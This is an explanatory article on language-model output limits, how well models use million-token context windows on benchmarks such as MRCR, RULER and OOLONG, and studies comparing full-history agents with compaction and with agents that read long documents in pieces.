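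Long prose can also stray from its instructions or become repetitive. In *LongGenBench* (2024), Wu, Hee and colleagues asked ten models for texts of about 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, such as a diary for a whole year, with instructions for what should happen at particular points. The models followed fewer of the instructions as the texts got longer. A phrase that has occurred several times in the context becomes more probable, and each repetition strengthens the effect, so a model may get stuck in a loop. An output limit at least stops such a response before it uses a million tokens.

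Both studies used models that have since been replaced, and neither tested responses near 128,000 tokens. Accuracy also declines when a long prompt fills the context, so that decline alone can't explain why providers accept a million tokens of input but not of output. Problems caused by a model's own earlier mistakes are a better explanation, but they seem to affect reasoning models much less, and Google now allows a million output tokens with Gemini 4. Degradation may therefore have contributed more to the low limits of 2024 than to current ones.

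### Anthropic's 300,000-token limit

On March 30, 2026, Anthropic raised the output limit for batch jobs with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 300,000 tokens, but kept a much lower limit for ordinary requests. It now offers the higher limit for nine models, all of which are otherwise limited to 128,000 tokens. Among them are the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Anthropic suggests using the higher limit for book-length drafts, large amounts of code and long chains of reasoning. It doesn't offer this limit for Claude Fable 5.2 and doesn't explain why.

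This is good evidence that 128,000 tokens is a served limit, because the model name is the same and only the way of submitting the request differs. Long responses are easier to serve in a batch job because nobody is waiting for the text as it appears and the customer's program doesn't have to keep a connection open. Anthropic has up to 24 hours to finish the job, so it can run long responses when demand is low. It charges half the usual price for batch jobs, so a 300,000-token response from Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $3.

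Anthropic says that a response of this length can take more than an hour. At the 52.8 tokens per second reported for Claude Opus 5, it would take about 95 minutes.

The limits also depend on who provides the model. According to a May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Batch processing*, the 300,000-token option was not available through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. In *Antigravity caps all models at 64k output tokens*, another post on Google's forum, a user reports that Google's programming tool Antigravity stopped Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 at 65,535 tokens, about half of what Anthropic's own API allowed. That is almost exactly the limit of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Google may have applied one setting to every model.

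A provider can also change a model's limit after its release. In May, the standard limit for the three models with the batch option ranged from 64K to 128K. By November, it was 128K for all three, so Anthropic seems to have doubled the limit for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The batch option's limit of 300,000 tokens isn't necessarily the most these models could write. At 50 tokens per second, a response could reach a million tokens in less than six hours, well within the 24 hours allowed, so time can't be the only reason for the limit. Other reasons might be memory, the length of responses in training, or a decline in quality, but Anthropic has published no measurements that would distinguish them.

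### Continuing over several requests

A customer can get text longer than the output limit by requesting it in parts. When a response reaches the limit, the customer's program sends back the original prompt and the text so far, and the model continues. If the model receives the same tokens, the next token has the same probabilities as it would have without the interruption, apart from rounding differences. The output limit therefore applies to each request separately, while the context window still limits the combined length of the prompt and output.

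A model often doesn't resume a response exactly where it stopped. Older Claude models let a developer supply the beginning of a response and could continue it from the middle of a sentence. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 don't support this, so a developer has to add a new message asking the model to continue. The model may then repeat a passage, write a new introduction or change its tone. Google's segments for Gemini 4 serve the same purpose, but the continuation is built into the product.

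Each continuation also has to include all the earlier text as input. Suppose a developer uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 to write 512,000 tokens in four responses of 128,000. The output costs $5.12. The second, third and fourth requests contain 128,000, 256,000 and 384,000 tokens of earlier text. Those 768,000 tokens add $1.54 at the normal input price. With prompt caching, reading the same text costs about $0.08, plus a charge for storing it.

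Once the text fills the window, compaction replaces earlier text with a summary so the model can keep writing indefinitely, but the model may contradict a detail that the summary left out. For a long report or novel, keeping a plan in the context throughout can reduce this problem. *LongWriter* similarly used an outline to produce its training examples.

Programming agents rarely run into the output limit, because they work in many short steps, each of which is a separate response. An agent writes a file, runs a test, reads the result and makes a change. Anthropic describes one of its reasoning settings as suited to tasks of more than 30 minutes with budgets in the millions of tokens. During such a task, an agent can produce far more than 128,000 tokens without any single response coming close to the limit. It also gets outside feedback after each step, which gives it a chance to find mistakes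 before building on them.

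## How much of the context window models can use

A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them poorly. By late 2026, the best models could find and reproduce a passage almost anywhere in a million-token text, but on tasks that require combining information from many places, their accuracy still fell as the text got longer. Two recent studies suggest that models can do much of this work without a long context, by reading the text a little at a time.

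### What the tests ask

In the simplest test, Needle in a Haystack (2023), a model must retrieve a fact from one sentence hidden in a long series of unrelated essays. The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models answered best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of the prompt and did worse when it was in between, an effect they called "lost in the middle". Eight of the 13 tasks in RULER, a 2024 benchmark, are variants of the needle test, and the others require a model to trace variables, find common words or combine facts. In 2025, Chroma's *Context Rot* reported that 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

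In the MRCR test, a model must return one of several similar texts from a long conversation. The hardest version has eight such texts. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives "Return the 2nd poem about tapirs" as a typical request.

NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes the words shared by the question and the passage that make the passage easy to find. The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, while the question asks who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32K tokens.

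Each answer in OOLONG-synth depends on the whole text, which consists of many short items, such as messages. The questions are about how many items belong to a category, which user wrote most of them, or how the numbers changed over time. The text doesn't give each item's category, so the model has to classify every item and then add up the results.

GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of connections in a network. For its easier questions, the model must find the points that lead directly to a given point. For the harder ones, it must find the points that a search reaches after several steps.

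Two other tests use real documents. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. AA-LCR, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions about sets of documents that average 100,000 tokens. In one question, the model is given four documents and must rank industries, excluding broadcasting, by their consumer-related infringements over three decades.

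### Scores by length

The table shows results on the eight-item version of MRCR. The scores for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 come from a comparison by CodingFleet, and the score for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 comes from AnotherWrapper's *OpenAI MRCR v2 8-needle (256K-512K)*. OpenAI reported the rest.

| Model | 256K–512K tokens | 512K–1M tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2% |
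| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 98.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra both have windows of about a million tokens, so the improvement must have come from better use of the window. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems of long contexts. Progress hasn't been steady, though. CodingFleet lists 76% at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice its successor's score. OpenAI publishes the test, and a developer can easily generate similar conversations for training, so a high score doesn't guarantee equal skill with ordinary documents.

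RULER is also close to solved for leading models, at least up to 320K tokens. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 whole documents, and it scored 95.4% at both 10K and 320K tokens. On OOLONG-synth, the same model's score fell from 71.8% at 10K to 60.0% at 40K and 47.9% at 320K. Guessing would score about 16% at 320K. GPT-6 Astra may do better, but OpenAI lists only MRCR under long context in its announcement.

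GraphWalks shows a similar split between easier and harder questions. According to Agentpedia, which summarizes Anthropic's own results, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on the easier questions. On the harder ones, it scored 91.1 at 256K and 79.4 at a million. Each step of the search in the harder questions depends on the one before, so a single missed connection can make all the later steps wrong.

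Anthropic has since changed what it measures, and its 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 list only ProgramBench under long context. In this test, a model gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to write new code that behaves the same way. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, in runs that sometimes filled the whole 1M-token window. The test is closer to real work than finding poems, but Anthropic doesn't break the score down by length, so the score can't show whether the model gets worse as the window fills.

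### Compaction during long tasks

In November 2026, Belcak and colleagues asked whether models need long contexts at all. They compared three ways of handling an agent's history:

- With full history, every action and result stays in the context until the task ends.
- With threshold compaction, the model writes a short brief when the conversation reaches a set length, and a new conversation starts from the original task and that brief.
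- With single-action compaction, the model takes one action, updates its brief and starts again.

The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on six sets of tasks. The two SWE-bench sets consist of real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line work. FRAMES consists of questions whose answers combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. BFCLv3 tests tool use over several turns, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. The table compares keeping the full history with limiting it to 16,000 tokens, where compaction starts at 12,000. Costs are for the whole benchmark at list prices.

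| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, accuracy (%) | Opus 4.5, cost | GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70.0 → 68.8 | $420 → $313 | 84.4 → 84.6 | $168 → $203 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 66.3 → 64.3 | $327 → $185 | 79.3 → 77.7 | $88 → $124 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 47.2 → 48.3 | $88 → $90 | 87.6 → 85.4 | $49 → $61 |
| FRAMES | 81.0 → 79.6 | $508 → $328 | 90.2 → 87.1 | $207 → $272 |
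| BFCLv3 | 62.0 → 61.5 | $35 → $34 | 39.5 → 39.0 | $15 → $15 |
| τ²-bench | 79.3 → 79.3 | $80 → $83 | 73.9 → 74.5 | $50 → $65 |

Accuracy changed little across all the limits tested, from 8K to 48K, with a largest loss of 3.7 points and a largest gain of 5.6. Even single-action compaction, which kept the median task's longest context below 10,000 tokens, lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 3.3 on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better with it than with full history. Belcak and colleagues therefore propose training models to work this way by default, carrying a written state from one action to the next.

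The savings are less certain. Belcak and colleagues estimate that compaction made these tasks 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but that estimate assumes an 80% discount for a 16K window. At list prices, GPT-5.6 Sol cost more with compaction in 21 of the 22 settings. On SWE-bench Verified with the 16K limit, reading 54 million fewer cached tokens saved $22, but writing 2.2 million more tokens added $44 and reading 3.3 million more uncached tokens added $13. Unless providers charge less for short contexts, they keep most of the benefit.

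Compaction lowered both models' accuracy on FRAMES at every limit, perhaps because an agent that gathers facts from many articles can't be sure which of them the final answer will need. The study's five open-weights models, which are smaller, also all did worse on SWE-bench Verified at the 16K limit. Their losses ranged from 3.6 points for Qwen 3.6 27B to 49.4 for Qwen 3 Coder Next, with Step 3.7 Flash losing 13.4. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% because it writes so much at each step that it had little room to make progress between compactions.

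Ordinary summaries gave too much weight to whatever the history repeated. The best briefs contained a nearly exact copy of the task, the current work and next steps, and only the facts needed for the remaining work.

Most of these tasks were fairly short. With full history, the median SWE-bench Verified task took only 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the median FRAMES question took 14,000 and 10,000, respectively. At the 48K limit, more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks never triggered a compaction, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.4 points higher than with full history. Chance probably explains much of that gain. The results show that compaction is fairly safe for tasks of this size, but they are weak evidence about work that builds up several hundred thousand tokens of relevant history.

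### Reading long documents in pieces

Belcak and colleagues also ran seven tests with long documents. They saved each document as a file and gave the model commands to search it and to read up to 8,000 characters at a time. They compared this with a baseline in which the model read the whole document. To answer a question about infringements, the model with search commands looked for phrases such as "infringement notices" and then read the 28 lines around a match. The context limit was 16K tokens, except in the needle test, where it was 48K.

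| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, accuracy (%) | Opus 4.5, cost | GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 → 67.6 | $275 → $185 | 70.8 → 72.6 | $79 → $90 |
| LOONG | 70.1 → 79.3 | $1,368 → $502 | 79.3 → 82.7 | $1,090 → $423 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 → 84.0 | $52 → $27 | 82.0 → 83.0 | $38 → $12 |
| Needle in a Haystack | 60.0 → 100 | $74 → $4 | 80.0 → 100 | $56 → $0.80 |
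| RULER | 62.5 → 95.7 | $880 → $103 | 65.5 → 96.4 | $726 → $45 |
| Counting-Stars | 98.5 → 99.7 | $55 → $11 | 99.3 → 99.7 | $44 → $5 |
| BABILong | 67.1 → 92.0 | $361 → $57 | 70.7 → 94.0 | $284 → $16 |

LOONG asks questions about several financial reports, legal cases or papers at once. Counting-Stars scatters 32 numbers through a text, and BABILong hides the facts of a small reasoning puzzle in a book.

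Here the agent saves money even at list prices, because it never reads most of the text. The gains in accuracy are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5's window holds 200K tokens, so it can't have received all of a RULER document of 256K or 500K. GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of about a million, but its baseline may also have used shortened documents. The BABILong texts ranged from 64K to 1M tokens and would average about 390,000 if the five lengths were equally common, but the reported token counts average only about 130,000 per question for either model. GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.5% on RULER also looks low next to the 95.4% that Sandlund measured for the older GPT-5.4 at 320K.

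On some tests, the agents also wrote far more before answering. On LOONG, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 190 tokens per question when it had the whole text in its context window and more than 3,000 as an agent. Some of its nine-point gain may therefore come from extra reasoning.

AA-LCR avoids the first problem because its documents fit in both models' windows. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83 questions correctly when it searched the documents as an agent and 82 when it read the full text. On this evidence, a strong model that searches a document does about as well as one that reads all of it, at a third of the price.

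### A small model that calls itself

Sandlund took this idea further in October 2026 by training a model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to divide up a document by itself. The model could use only 8,000 tokens of context at a time. It had one tool for reading a chosen stretch of the document and another for starting a fresh copy of itself with whatever instructions it wrote.

When order doesn't matter, as in counting, the model splits the document in half and gives each half to a new copy of itself, which splits it again, and so on until the pieces are short. The last copies each count the items in one piece, and the copies above them add up the counts. If each of the last copies reads 5,000 tokens, a 320,000-token document needs 64 of them and six rounds of splitting. When order matters, one copy reads the first piece, updates a running result and passes it to the next copy along with the rest of the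 document. If a piece ends in the middle of an item, the copy reads 200 more tokens at a time until the item is complete.

Without training, models rarely divided documents well among copies of themselves. Some tried to read the whole document at once, and others passed the original question unchanged to a copy. Claude Opus 4.6 did divide documents, but it started so many copies that a 100-question test cost more than $300, and it still overcounted. Sandlund therefore fine-tuned the small model on synthetic examples of good divisions, with documents of up to 14,000 tokens.

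The table compares it with GPT-5.4, which had the full document in a 1M window. Scores are percentages.

| Document length | RULER, GPT-5.4 | RULER, small model | OOLONG-synth, GPT-5.4 | OOLONG-synth, small model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10K | 95.4 | 94.9 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| 40K | 95.4 | 92.9 | 60.0 | 53.5 |
| 80K | 95.4 | 88.5 | 53.9 | 56.1 |
| 160K | 92.9 | 86.8 | 55.6 | 46.4 |
| 320K | 95.4 | 85.8 | 47.9 | 47.0 |

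Above 40K tokens, the small model roughly matched GPT-5.4 on OOLONG-synth. Each score rests on only 30 questions, so even the nine-point gap at 160K could be chance. Their scores converged mainly because GPT-5.4's fell faster as length increased, while the small model's started lower. The total work grows only linearly with document length, and many copies can run at once.

Dividing the text also has weaknesses. On the RULER task that asks for the most common words, the small model's score fell from 100% at 10K to 18% at 320K. Each copy of the model passed on only part of its word counts, and as the documents grew, filler words made the common ones harder to identify. The score for tracking variables through the text fell from 100% to 64%. GPT-5.4 also poorly represents current long-context models, since GPT-6 Astra scores far higher on MRCR.

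### The case for long windows

Reading a long text in pieces works when each piece can yield a short result, such as a count, that is enough for the final answer. It works less well when any passage might matter in combination with any other.

Suppose a lawyer wants to know whether any two clauses in a million tokens of contracts contradict each other. A model with an 8,000-token context can compare two 4,000-token pieces at a time. The text has 250 such pieces, which form 31,125 pairs, so checking them all means reading about 249 million tokens. A model with a million-token window reads the text once, and its attention layers can compare every clause with every earlier one. A search by subject would rule out most pairs, but it could miss two clauses that conflict without sharing any terms. The OOLONG results give some reason to doubt that a model with all the contracts in its context would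 reliably find the conflict.

Summaries lose information by design. Belcak and colleagues give the example of an agent that tosses coins and later has to report a particular toss, which a fixed-length summary can't support if the series of tosses is unlimited. They instead save the complete history outside the context and let the agent search it, which turns the problem into reading a long document.

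This remedy assumes that the agent knows what to look for. Suppose an agent sees a strange line in a log, judges it irrelevant and leaves it out of its brief. If the line explains a failure 50 steps later, the agent may have no reason to search for it. With the full history, the line would still be in context. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that compaction can also drop a user's earlier preferences, and that when an agent works with a person, its brief has to anticipate whatever the user might ask next. Apart from the simulated customers in τ²-bench and the scripted turns in BFCLv3, their tests cover agents working alone.

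Belcak and colleagues also didn't include NoLiMa, which would be a natural test of an agent that searches for words. They attribute the perfect needle scores partly to words that the question and the hidden sentence share. Their agents can look up synonyms, but a list of synonyms for "Dresden" wouldn't include an opera house. They say their evidence doesn't rule out that some tasks benefit from a long context.

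AI companies have so far combined the two approaches. In its Codex programming tool, OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search the earlier windows, because repeated summaries can leave out details such as why a fix failed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, each with its own context. In Anthropic's ProgramBench experiments with Claude Fable 5.1, a lead agent that could start subagents reached a higher final score than a single agent, but used more tokens. Every agent in those teams could use up to a million tokens, so the experiments don't show whether short windows would have been enough.
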